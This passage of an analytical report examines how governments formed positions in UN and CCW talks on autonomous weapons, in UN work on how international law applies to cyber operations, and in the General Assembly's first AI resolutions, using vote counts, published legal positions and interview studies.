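The group finished its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, so it kept the core of the disputed phrase. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to passages that most delegations supported. The December draft applied its rules to the design and development of weapons as well as their use, called for due regard to ethical considerations, and required compliance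 with international law in general. The final report left out design, development and ethics, and narrowed the legal requirement to humanitarian law. It also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These four words are not in the December draft, so delegations had apparently added them in 2026 before others had them removed.

The cuts reveal some of the interests of the governments that wanted them. A state that removes "design and development" is protecting its engineers and manufacturers from rules that would apply before a weapon exists. A state that replaces "international law" with humanitarian law is keeping human rights law out of the discussion. In 2019 these governments only had to accept 11 general principles. By 2026 the drafting had forced them to identify particular words they could not accept, which showed others much more about their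 positions. This does not show that they learned anything from the drafting, because a government must already know its interests to recognise the words that threaten them.

Drafting also gives no information about the delegations that kept quiet, because a government that never spoke appears to have agreed to the whole text. Blanchard and Goussac describe the rolling text as the repository of states' views, but it contains only the views that some state expressed and no other state objected to.

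### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and journalists usually measure progress by counting governments, but the totals are easy to misread. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. On 29 October 2026, 163 governments voted for a new resolution in the First Committee (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The increase of 11 does not necessarily mean that 11 governments changed their minds.

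They probably had not, because the two votes took place at different stages. The better comparison is with the First Committee's vote on the 2023 resolution, held before the full Assembly voted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2024) reports 164 votes in favour of the text, which had the backing of Austria and 43 co-sponsors. On this comparison, support fell by one vote in three years. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states behind the 2025 resolution, so the total also moves up and down by several votes, as expected when some delegations miss the vote. Support was almost at its maximum in the first year, so the vote totals cannot show whether governments have learned anything since. A yes vote also reveals little about what a government wants, since the United States voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing a treaty.

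Joint statements came to commit governments to far more. In 2022, 70 states gathered by Austria called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" without setting any out. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement for 42 states, 39 of them parties to the CCW, declaring that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text. By signing, they endorsed a document that contained a definition, several prohibitions and a list of practical measures. A government could have signed both statements without reading either, but the talks had at least improved the text that an uninformed government could borrow.

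By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. A year earlier, 39 parties had been in favour. The increase probably had more to do with the approaching review conference, and with campaigners and friendly delegations asking for signatures, than with 31 ministries all finishing their study of the subject in twelve months. Some governments may also have decided earlier and waited to sign. Blanchard and Goussac found their interviewees agreed that it would be wrong to decide the next step before the group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so a late signature could reflect a settled view about timing.

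However, Stop Killer Robots points out that the signatories of the paper Brazil submitted included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and states that such weapons might harm most. The interests view would lead us to expect only the second group to sign. But a government can support negotiations without committing to the result, and one that intends to buy these weapons may want to be present when others write the rules.

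The largest totals come from the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own tallies. During the November conference it counted 98 states, which JURIST described as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. In its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign called both groups supporters. In the same week, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, the campaign also gave a total of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. The higher figure presumably includes states outside the CCW and statements made in other forums. Both figures could be right, but a government may say it is "open to negotiating" either after long discussion or because it has no view and wants to end the conversation.

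Requesting a conference to negotiate a new protocol would be a stricter test of commitment than any of these counts. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can have one convened, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). With 128 parties, a majority is 65. The 70 parties on record by September were enough, but the governments leading the push instead asked the review conference for a mandate, which any single party could block. They had reason to, since a conference called over the objections of Russia and the United States would have started badly, and a new protocol would still have needed consensus. Nobody asked the 70 to take this harder step, so we do not know how many would have.

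### What officials weigh at home

Public statements may make governments look less thoughtful than they are. In their interviews, Blanchard and Goussac identified eight factors that officials weigh when forming a position: how much a new rule would cover and demand, what effect it would have, when to act, how it would fit with other talks, whether a modest result is worth having, the political situation at home and abroad, the legitimacy of the forum, and which states would take part.

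The officials disagreed on most of these points in ways that never come up in a five-minute speech. One said it would be unacceptable to ban only weapons that do not exist. Blanchard and Goussac think this view may reflect a fear that states with modest ambitions will use any result, however weak, to argue that they have done their duty. Other officials thought that even a weak declaration would give them something to build on. Some expected a binding treaty to take another ten years. Many supporters of talks in New York valued them chiefly as a way to put pressure on Geneva. Officials keep such views private partly because speaking time is short and partly because government policymaking is often confidential.

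This is good evidence that the officials were thinking, and that a bland statement does not necessarily mean a ministry has done little work. However, nearly all eight factors concern diplomacy, so thirteen years of talks may have made diplomats expert mainly in the negotiations. An official can have subtle views on forums, timing and allies without knowing how a weapon's software recognises a tank. Blanchard and Goussac asked about policy options, so their study cannot show how much anybody understood about the technology.

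Some of the interviewees claimed a wider effect, saying that the group's discussions were already influencing national positions on developing, buying and using autonomous weapons, and had produced some common understanding of how the law applies. This is the most direct testimony for the learning view from inside the process. It would be stronger with an example, but Blanchard and Goussac do not name a country that altered a purchase or rewrote a manual. They add only that the behaviour of armed forces has "presumably" changed too. They do not give the number of interviewees, so it is unclear how many people "some" refers to. People who have spent years in a negotiation also have a reason to believe that it matters. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the research, and the Netherlands was chairing the talks.

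It also matters which part of the government learns. Foreign ministries usually send the diplomats, while defence ministries buy the weapons and train the people who use them. According to the interviewees, defence ministries care more about military usefulness and may also resist a proposal because they expect trouble applying new rules at home. If the two ministries rarely talk, a diplomat may come back from Geneva understanding the subject much better but have no effect on the next weapons contract. Line-by-line drafting should help, because only the air force can tell diplomats whether a drone can meet a limit on flying time.

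Singapore went further than most latecomers when it moved from observer to party to the CCW in March 2024. Joining commits a state to more than signing a joint statement does, since a new party has to accept at least two of the treaty's protocols. It also lets the state block decisions, which are taken by consensus. But Singapore already had its own principles for military AI by then, so it did not need the CCW to give it a policy. As an observer, it may have learned that the group was likely to produce rules that would affect it. An informed government that wants to influence such rules has good reason to join, so Singapore's decision fits the interests view about as well as the learning view.

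For governments without Singapore's resources, the General Assembly arranged two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) explains that one aim was to let delegations with no presence in Geneva learn about the subject. It judged the meeting a success, with at least 96 states taking an active part. Bode had counted formal contributions from 74 parties over five years in Geneva, and the difference suggests that the cost of attending had kept some governments quiet. Taking part for two days doesn't give a government a policy, but it may be a first step towards one.

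### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the expert group's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had prepared the most ambitious proposal. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol before the end of that year. Their proposal relied on the elements the expert group had agreed in September and listed no prohibitions of its own.

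Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Peru belongs to the group of mostly small states that had drafted a complete protocol some years earlier, so it had thought about the content. But Schialer made this proposal as the incoming chair of one of the conference's committees, so it probably reflects what he thought others might accept more than what Peru wanted.

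The United States favoured voluntary norms, as it had in substance since at least 2023. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and cited its own 2024 working paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. It had told the First Committee almost the same thing in 2023. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

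The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether it should be legally binding until the drafting is over. The mandate kept Peru's two years but dropped the commitment to negotiate a protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told reporters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

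The wording of successive mandates suggests that the diplomat had a point. In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss questions, and in 2016 to explore options. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous and far too weak. The 2023 mandate referred to elements of an instrument, and the 2026 mandate to an instrument. Russia got the verb "elaborate" put back after midnight, but the group now has something more definite to elaborate than it had in 2021.

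Russia and the United States accepted each of these steps, but there is little sign that anyone persuaded them. Their arguments changed much less than the mandates did, and in September they were still removing passages that went beyond the law they already accepted. The interests view explains their conduct best, though it is weaker at explaining why they let the text advance when either could have stopped it. Perhaps they judged that a harmless mandate in a forum where they have a veto was better than a treaty negotiated elsewhere. If so, the large number of states on the other side influenced what they would tolerate, even if many of those states had never studied the subject.

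The best evidence for the learning view comes from governments that kept attending and helped to draft texts. Brazil asked a good question in 2014, was working on the meaning of human control by 2019, and helped to lead the states that wanted to negotiate in 2025 and 2026. Ecuador, Costa Rica and Panama, with far fewer diplomats, moved from calling for rules to proposing them. We cannot rule out that a few committed individuals account for much of this, or that some of these governments would have taken up the subject anyway. But their positions did become more detailed after long participation, and several have no large military programme whose interests could have determined the details.

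The record of most other governments fits the borrowing view. Between 150 and 165 governments will vote for a resolution and about 100 will speak favourably of a treaty, but only 36 had supplied definitions by 2023 and only 49 wrote to the Secretary-General individually in 2024. A shortage of time in any one year can't explain so wide a gap. The borrowed text improved as the group's draft grew more detailed, so governments that signed up to it acquired better positions without necessarily understanding them any better.

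The next two years should test some of those positions. The expert group has to draft the provisions and recommend whether they should bind the parties, so governments that were only "open to" a binding instrument in 2026 will have a text to accept or refuse. They will need to find out whether their own air defences and drones would comply with it. The consensus rule also allows them to let the text pass by saying nothing.

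## Cyber operations: from small expert groups to published legal positions

Over the same years, governments at the UN also discussed state cyber operations, in which one state uses computer networks to spy on another, disrupt its services or damage its systems. Much of the argument was about how existing international law applies to these operations, a narrower question than the one about autonomous weapons. Governments had more than ten years to answer it, and many received training and written guidance. If a precise question, time and practical help improve governments' positions, the improvement should be visible here.

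### From 25 seats to 193

Cyber security has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1999. For most of the next two decades the Assembly left the detail to six GGEs, the first with 15 members and the last with 25. Other governments could send their views to the Secretary-General, but they had no part in the drafting.

The group that reported in 2013 was the first to agree that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. The next group listed the most important principles, including sovereign equality and non-intervention in other states' affairs, and the Assembly welcomed its report in 2015. A government could accept all this without deciding whether any particular operation was legal. The group after that tried to go further but ended in 2017 without consensus, partly because its members disagreed about how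 the law applies, according to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026).

For the sixth group, which met from 2019 to 2021, the Assembly wanted members' written views on that question. The UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) contains 15 of them. The other ten members did not contribute, though China and France published their views separately. All ten had a seat, an expert and about two years to write, so even these conditions do not guarantee that a government will submit its views.

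An OEWG met alongside the sixth group, and a second one held eleven sessions between December 2021 and July 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher counted the states that spoke on international law at each session of the second group. The number rose unevenly, from 44 at the first session to 73 at the last. More states spoke at the four July sessions, when delegations negotiated a report, than at the other seven, with averages of about 74 and 52. In all, 116 states spoke on the subject at least once, and the other 77 UN members never did.

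Some of the governments that spoke most often on international law have not published a position, including Malaysia (27 times), South Africa (26) and Mexico (24). Denmark has published one, although it spoke only twice.

The second OEWG's final report created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which is open to every member state. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and scheduled its first full session for July, according to UNODA. Two smaller groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the group on building countries' capacities, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

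Neither group is devoted to international law. Russia and Iran had wanted a group on the subject, while Canada, France and the United States preferred to bring law into every discussion. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists international law among the mechanism's five subjects, so governments can still raise it at the yearly full session. In July 2026, international law shared a day with two other items.

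### Whether a break-in violates sovereignty

Every government says it respects other states' sovereignty, but governments disagree about what this forbids online. Suppose hackers working for a foreign army break into a country's tax office, copy its files and take its website down for a day. Nobody gets hurt and no equipment breaks, so the operation is unlikely to count as a use of force. It probably isn't prohibited intervention either, because the law prohibits intervention only if it is coercive, and the attackers aren't trying to make the government change a policy.

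Whether the attackers have broken international law may then depend on whether sovereignty is a rule or only a principle from which other rules derive. If it is a rule, the break-in can violate it, in which case the victim may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps that the law allows to make a wrongdoer comply. If it is only a principle, the attackers have been unfriendly but may have broken no law, and the victim can respond only in ways that were lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats.

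A government that calls sovereignty a rule may be declaring some of its own intelligence service's work in foreign networks illegal. A country that mostly expects to be a victim has less to lose from a strict rule. Foreign ministry lawyers cannot settle whether sovereignty is a rule without the defence ministry and the intelligence services, and they cannot derive the answer from a general commitment to international law.

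Britain treats sovereignty as a principle that a cyber operation cannot itself breach. The United States partly supports this view. Most other NATO members with published views call sovereignty a rule, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a study by the lawyers Ágnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. Brazil, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have also called it a rule.

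Governments that take this view have to decide how much harm amounts to a breach. Most NATO members would probably count physical damage or injury, disregard trivial effects and judge everything in between case by case. The African Union's common position is stricter and treats a state's unauthorised access to systems on another state's territory as unlawful even if the access does no harm. Under that position, the break-in at the tax office would be illegal as soon as the hackers were inside, whereas many NATO members would first want to know how much damage the lost day had done.

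Governments have divided along more familiar lines over whether cyberspace needs a new treaty. Russia, China, Cuba and Iran want one, and no NATO member's published position calls for one. But close allies disagree about sovereignty, which is hard to explain if they mainly copy their legal views from each other. This disagreement also fits poorly with the interests view, because France and the Netherlands both have capable cyber forces and still call sovereignty a rule.

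Delegates in the OEWG could not resolve the dispute. In 2024 they agreed that sovereignty, and the principles that "flow from" it, apply to states' cyber activities. This wording largely repeated the 2013 report, and both Britain and its critics could accept it. Governments have given more specific views in the positions they published themselves.

### How many governments have answered

When the second OEWG began in December 2021, 23 governments had published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. Another 12 published theirs before it ended, about three a year. In September 2025, Kasper told the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers that there were 35 national positions and two common ones. The first national position dated from 2012, but she saw a clear trend only from about 2018 or 2019. Belgium and Slovenia have since published positions, bringing the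 national total to 37, the figure given in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, October 2026).

Kasper also said that over 100 states had expressed a view, individually or in common. The common positions of the African Union, with 55 members, and the EU, with 27, account for 82 states. Another 21 states outside both unions have their own positions, which brings the total to 103. Fifteen EU members and one African state, Kenya, also have their own positions, so the other 66 members of the two unions have only a common text. Belgium and Slovenia did not raise the total, because the EU's declaration already covered them.

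Most of the national positions come from richer countries. Eighteen of the 37 come from the UN's Western group, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from Africa. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024) reported that the Western group accounted for more than half of the 29 positions then published, so the imbalance has eased only slightly.

The question about cyber law has had fewer answers than the UN's 2024 letter on autonomous weapons, which 49 governments answered individually within months, but the answers on cyber law are more specific. Of the 30 positions UNIDIR examined in March 2024, including the African Union's, 28 dealt with sovereignty, 26 with how to attribute an operation to a state, and 25 with countermeasures. Many of these governments took sides on the topics they raised rather than just mentioning them. Britain, Czechia and New Zealand have also revised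 their texts, which is one sign of an informed position.

The answers may be better partly because so few governments gave one. An official can answer a general question about human control with a sentence about human dignity, but a question about countermeasures requires legal expertise. Governments without an available lawyer may therefore not have answered, leaving mostly well-staffed ones to publish. If so, some of the difference in quality arose because the governments that responded were already able to answer a precise question, and not because the question was precise.

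### Two guides and ten steps

UNIDIR based its compendium on a workshop it held in Geneva in January 2024. Nineteen governments with published positions sent representatives, including Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The advice therefore comes from governments that finished their positions, and it includes little about why others gave up.

In 2025 Kubo Mačák, Talita Dias and Kasper published a longer guide, CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The three lawyers drew on closed roundtables held in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024. According to the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions on cyber*, 77 officials from 46 states took part. Only 35 governments had published a position a year later,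 so at least 11 of the 46 states had none at the time of the roundtables. The roundtables are therefore a better source on what holds governments back.

Kasper reported that many of these officials worried that if their governments had no position, others might take silence for consent, or richer countries might settle the law without them. Some saw cyber law as a rare chance to be "lawmakers" rather than "lawtakers". Publishing a position can also warn other states which operations a government will treat as illegal, and give its own ministries a common position in a crisis. The obstacles included a shortage of trained people, a lack of political will, secrecy and disagreement.

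Nearly all participants thought that published positions carried some legal weight, but they disagreed about what kind. Many thought a position could help interpret treaties such as the UN Charter. It could also be evidence of what a state believes the law requires, one of the two things needed to create customary law. A few thought it might legally bind the government that issued it. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports a new study's recommendation that governments reduce this uncertainty. A reply to a UN letter about autonomous weapons has no comparable weight, so lawyers have more reason to check every sentence of a cyber position.

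UNIDIR recommends ten steps for writing a legal position. Our diplomat's government would first decide what the position should cover, based on the threats the country faces. If criminal gangs abroad are the main worry, the government may want to say what it expects of the states they operate from. It would then put one ministry in charge, with a written mandate and ideally a small drafting group that includes people who understand the technology. The third and fourth steps are to find out whose approval the text will need, secure a budget and set a timetable.

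The fifth step is training, which can include exercises built around an imagined attack. The sixth covers sources for the drafters, including UN reports, court judgments, academic work and other governments' positions. UNIDIR recommends taking inspiration from those positions as early as the first step, when officials are still choosing which areas of law to cover. This makes borrowing easy, so the advice to assess the country's own threats and priorities is important. Without that assessment, a drafting group may borrow a paragraph from the French or Brazilian position without asking whether it meets the country's needs.

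The seventh step is consultation, starting with an early outline that other ministries can dispute before anyone is attached to the wording. UNIDIR advises governments to write clearly, include practical examples and admit which points they have not settled. The last two steps are formal adoption and publication. Poland's cabinet adopted the text. Finland's foreign ministry submitted its position to a parliamentary committee, although parliament did not formally enact it.

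Czechia followed much of this pattern. Its foreign ministry worked with the defence ministry and the national cyber security agency on a paper covering eleven issues, according to CIHOL, a Czech university centre for the law of armed conflict. Czechia says its paper reflects the views of a wide range of states, the Red Cross and academic projects such as the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of cyber law.

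Few small ministries could complete all ten steps quickly. In Plantera's *Where states draw the line in cyber law*, Kasper recommends starting with the most pressing or best-understood issues and adding others later. Dias argues that the work is useful even if the government never publishes anything, because it makes agencies talk to each other and prepares diplomats for negotiations. Dias's argument is close to the learning view, except that the officials have a method and outside help as well as a deadline.

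Some of this help comes from governments that have published positions and do not want a new cyber treaty. The foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan were among the handbook's lead partners, and the US government paid for UNIDIR's project. A government that believes existing law has gaps might reasonably ask whether a project about applying that law leaves room for its view. But Russia took part in UNIDIR's workshop, and UNIDIR notes that a published position can also help a government assess proposals for a treaty.

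### A Dutch letter and an African common position

The Dutch position began with a request from parliament, although by then the UN had been asking governments for their views for several years. According to UNIDIR, the foreign ministry worked on it with the defence, justice and interior ministries and sent it to parliament as an appendix to a letter. The members who had asked for the position could then question the minister about it.

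The African Union developed its common position differently. Its Commission on International Law, a body of jurists, prepared the draft, and its Peace and Security Council adopted it on 29 January 2024. While the text was in preparation, diplomats, experts and government lawyers from the region attended a training programme that Canada funded and helped to organise.

The African Union took a clear side in the argument over sovereignty by rejecting any minimum level of harm for a breach. Canada, which paid for the training, however, does not count negligible effects as a breach. The training therefore did not simply make African governments repeat Canada's views.

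Members can use the text in New York, where even a delegate whose government has no cyber lawyer can cite it, and Nigeria has spoken for the whole African Group on sovereignty. But the African Union also asked its members to consider issuing their own positions, and none had done so by October 2026. Kenya's position dates from 2021, before the request. Botswana, Malawi, Mauritius and Senegal told the OEWG that they were working on theirs.

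A common text is less useful inside a government. It cannot specify who in Malawi decides whether an intrusion came from a foreign state, or who may authorise a response. It may also commit members to more than they realise. If all unauthorised access is illegal, an African government with an active intelligence service has accepted that some of its own work abroad may be illegal. The commission's jurists surely understood this, but we do not know how many of the 55 governments checked what the text implied for their own operations.

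Several small states have instead signed a joint legal working paper with partners from other regions. Five governments signed the first version in 2023, eight signed the next, and 21 signed the last, in July 2025. Fiji, Kiribati and Vanuatu were among the 21, although none of them had a national position. Fiji and Vanuatu have said they were preparing one. Signing the joint paper may have been a step towards writing their own positions, but it is too early to know whether they will finish them.

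### Positions in a real attack

UNIDIR suggests that a published position makes a government better prepared for an attack, because officials already have a framework for classifying the operation and choosing a response. It does not name a government that has used its position this way, and a clear public example is hard to find. Governments that accuse another state of a cyber operation seldom say which legal rule it broke, and ministers receive the legal advice behind such decisions in private, so a position may have guided some decisions without outsiders knowing.

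Some governments published their positions after well-known cyberattacks. Criminals paralysed Ireland's health service in 2021 and much of Costa Rica's government in 2022, and both countries published positions in 2023. The attacks may have made the subject seem urgent, though the OEWG was also asking for national views at the time.

In September 2022, Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on Albanian government systems. It had no published legal position at the time and still had none in early 2026. A state may break off relations whenever it likes, so Albania did not need a theory of sovereignty to do this. Countermeasures would have required a legal argument, because they are lawful only against a state that has broken international law.

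### Silence by choice

Some governments may have studied the question and decided to say nothing. Liis Vihul, who runs the firm Cyber Law International, told Plantera that "ambiguity preserves flexibility" for some states. Kasper's presentation of the handbook also listed non-disclosure, strategic omissions and operational flexibility among the constraints on publishing. Publishing a strict rule limits a government's own options, and stating its exact red lines shows attackers how far they can go. A government that stays silent for these reasons could have analysed the question better than many that have published positions.

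This probably explains only a small part of the silence. Britain, China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have well-known cyber forces, and so the most freedom of action to protect, but all six have published positions. Most of the 156 UN members without a national position are unlikely to have comparable operations to hide. UNIDIR suggests limited awareness, a lack of resources and a belief that the matter is not urgent as possible reasons, and notes that some states have said so in the OEWG.

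India has not published a position, and its decision not to is more likely to be deliberate. It had a seat in the sixth expert group and spoke on international law 20 times in the second OEWG, so it is clearly aware of the issue. It may be keeping its options open, or its ministries may disagree.

A government can also keep its freedom of action by publishing its position. Britain defends its agencies' room to work abroad by saying openly that an operation cannot breach sovereignty as such, and it may persuade others to accept this. A government can publish on some topics and leave out the ones it finds sensitive. Complete silence may look like consent, although experts at the handbook's roundtables warned against assuming that it is.

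An exercise would help distinguish deliberate silence from a lack of analysis. Officials whose government is silent by choice should be able to advise their minister on the break-in at the tax office the same day, even if they would not share the advice. A government that had never studied the question would first have to find out who was responsible for answering it. UNIDIR ran a workshop built around such scenarios in November 2023, with support from governments including China, Russia and Britain. Many delegations then asked for scenario exercises to become a regular part of the UN talks, but the OEWG's final report did not mention these exercises.

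## The first UN resolutions on AI: agreement, then division

Governments still disagree about autonomous weapons and about sovereignty in cyberspace after more than a decade of talks. They seemed to agree on AI in general almost at once. The General Assembly adopted its first two AI resolutions within four months in 2024, and no government asked for a vote on either. By November 2026, nearly a third of the governments voting on a new AI text opposed it. They may have learned enough in between to disagree, or the early agreement may have been superficial from the start.

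### Two resolutions that nobody opposed

The United States led the first resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. Governments used it to encourage one another to write rules for civilian AI and to help poorer countries gain access to the technology, but they set no deadlines and promised no money. More than 120 other member states, over 60 percent of the UN's members, co-sponsored the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

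A delegation co-sponsors a draft by adding its name in the UN's online system, which it can usually do until the Assembly acts on the text. It need not have written any of the draft, and signing does not oblige it to explain the text or carry it out. A careful government will read the text and consult its ministries first, but a diplomat with standing instructions to support a friendly country's drafts can sign in a few minutes. Sponsors collect names because a long list discourages opposition, so the number of co-sponsors partly reflects how hard the sponsor's diplomats worked.

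Votes can also be hasty. Official UN records, such as the *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), include a category for "voting intentions", where delegations can state afterwards how they had meant to vote. Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia did this in November 2025 for a text on technology and development, according to a UN list for another committee.

China had co-sponsored the American text, and it led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It covered capacity-building, meaning the training, equipment and shared knowledge that poorer countries need to use AI. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States supported it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China had proposed it because the gap between rich and poor countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global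 AI*.

Fu also criticised American plans to restrict investment in China's AI sector. The two governments had agreed on a text about cooperation in AI while openly arguing over who could invest in AI. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". A Chinese diplomat could read this as a criticism of American restrictions and an American could read it as an endorsement of open markets, so neither government had to change a policy to accept it.

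Adoption without a vote also allows governments to go along with wording they dislike. In the 2025 session, Argentina told the Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, that it dissociated itself from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy. It would identify those paragraphs in a later note, according to a United Nations transcript. Few governments object so broadly, but counting a text adopted by consensus as 193 national positions includes some governments that reject parts of it.

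### Older wording with AI added

The most demanding paragraph of the March 2024 resolution is about human rights. In it, the Assembly stated that these rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It called on governments and others to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law or that puts people's rights at undue risk, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN adopts landmark resolution on Artificial Intelligence*. It also reaffirmed that people have the same rights online as offline.

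Much of this came from older texts. In 2012, when the Human Rights Council was mainly concerned with free expression on the internet, it affirmed that the same rights apply online and offline. In 2021 the UN's human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, called for a ban on AI applications that could not comply with human rights law. The Assembly kept her test but asked governments only to "refrain from or cease" using such systems. The promise to close digital divides, repeated throughout both 2024 resolutions, goes back at least to a UN summit on the information society in 2003. Many of these passages would still make sense if "the internet" replaced "artificial intelligence".

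Reusing earlier text helped governments agree because their lawyers already knew what they had accepted. The request to stop using certain systems was more specific to AI and could have been harder to accept, but the Assembly did not name any systems or appoint anyone to identify them. A government that scans faces in public squares can support the paragraph as long as it considers its own cameras lawful, which it presumably does. Governments could also support the paragraph without a list of the AI systems that their police and welfare agencies use or anyone able to test them, though an official would need both to apply it seriously.

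### Missing frontier risks

UN texts on AI usually pair promises with warnings. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) calls this way of talking about AI "dialectical" and quotes a 2024 General Assembly resolution stating that AI offers new opportunities for development but that its "improper or malicious" use could pose risks. Hardly any government would disagree with either the promise or the warning, and the pairing lets each government emphasize the one it prefers when speaking at home.

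The March resolution lists some risks, including discrimination, false information and wider inequality. It also mentions accidents and threats from malicious actors, which is the closest it comes to addressing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It does not treat those models as a separate problem or discuss the possibility that people could lose control of them. The July resolution is about access and gives these dangers even less attention.

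The main sponsors had heard of such risks. In November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had joined a declaration warning that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and naming cybersecurity and biotechnology among the areas of concern, as Natorski recounts. Less than five months later, the Assembly's text contained no comparable warning. Perhaps the sponsors expected that most members would care more about development, and that a text about catastrophe would take longer to negotiate. The omission therefore does not show that the sponsors were uninformed. Nor does it show what the other 165 members knew, since nobody had asked them about the subject.

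Five delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2022, and 128 of 194 did so in September 2026, more than raised climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). These speeches are better evidence of attention than co-sponsorship, because leaders choose their own subjects and have little time to speak. But a speechwriter can add a paragraph about AI without consulting anyone who works on it, and the count does not separate such paragraphs from considered policies.

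That month the Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". France had to argue that the risks were a matter of international security, so it needed some account of how AI might help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Governments had not needed one to co-sponsor the 2024 resolutions.

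### Military AI and a second request for views

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first resolution on AI in the military domain. It covered everything armed forces might do with AI, including analysing intelligence and planning supplies. The First Committee approved it in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea cast the two votes against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

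Governments named more concrete dangers here than in the civilian texts, such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for war. But they only encouraged one another to address them from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". The Assembly had used the same five adjectives, in the same order, in its 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. So drafters of resolutions also reuse text, and a ministry that repeats those adjectives in its reply may only be copying the question's wording.

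The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on matters other than autonomous weapons. This was a useful test because a government could not simply resend its 2024 letter, which was about autonomous weapons. An official would have to find out whether the armed forces used AI for anything else, and many defence ministries may not have had a list of such uses.

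The Secretary-General published the replies in June 2025 in report A/80/78. As with autonomous weapons, far fewer governments replied (a few dozen) than had voted for the request (159). Many replies followed the question closely, listing opportunities such as faster analysis and challenges such as biased data and escalation. A government can write such a reply without mentioning any system it owns or plans to buy. The more specific replies came largely from governments that had worked on the subject before the UN asked. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, could draw on the summits on military AI that they had started in 2023.

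The United States did not oppose the 2024 text, but it voted against the follow-up a year later, saying that the new text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Association connects this opposition with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. Trump had returned to office in January 2025, so the change of vote followed a change of government, as the interests view would predict. The US objection was also about who should control AI and did not depend on any new finding about what AI does in war.

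In the same session, the Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, it received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, about 40 fewer in favour than the general resolution had received a year earlier. Agreement shrank once a resolution dealt with something that particular governments own and want to keep to themselves. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States all voted against it. All five have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it.

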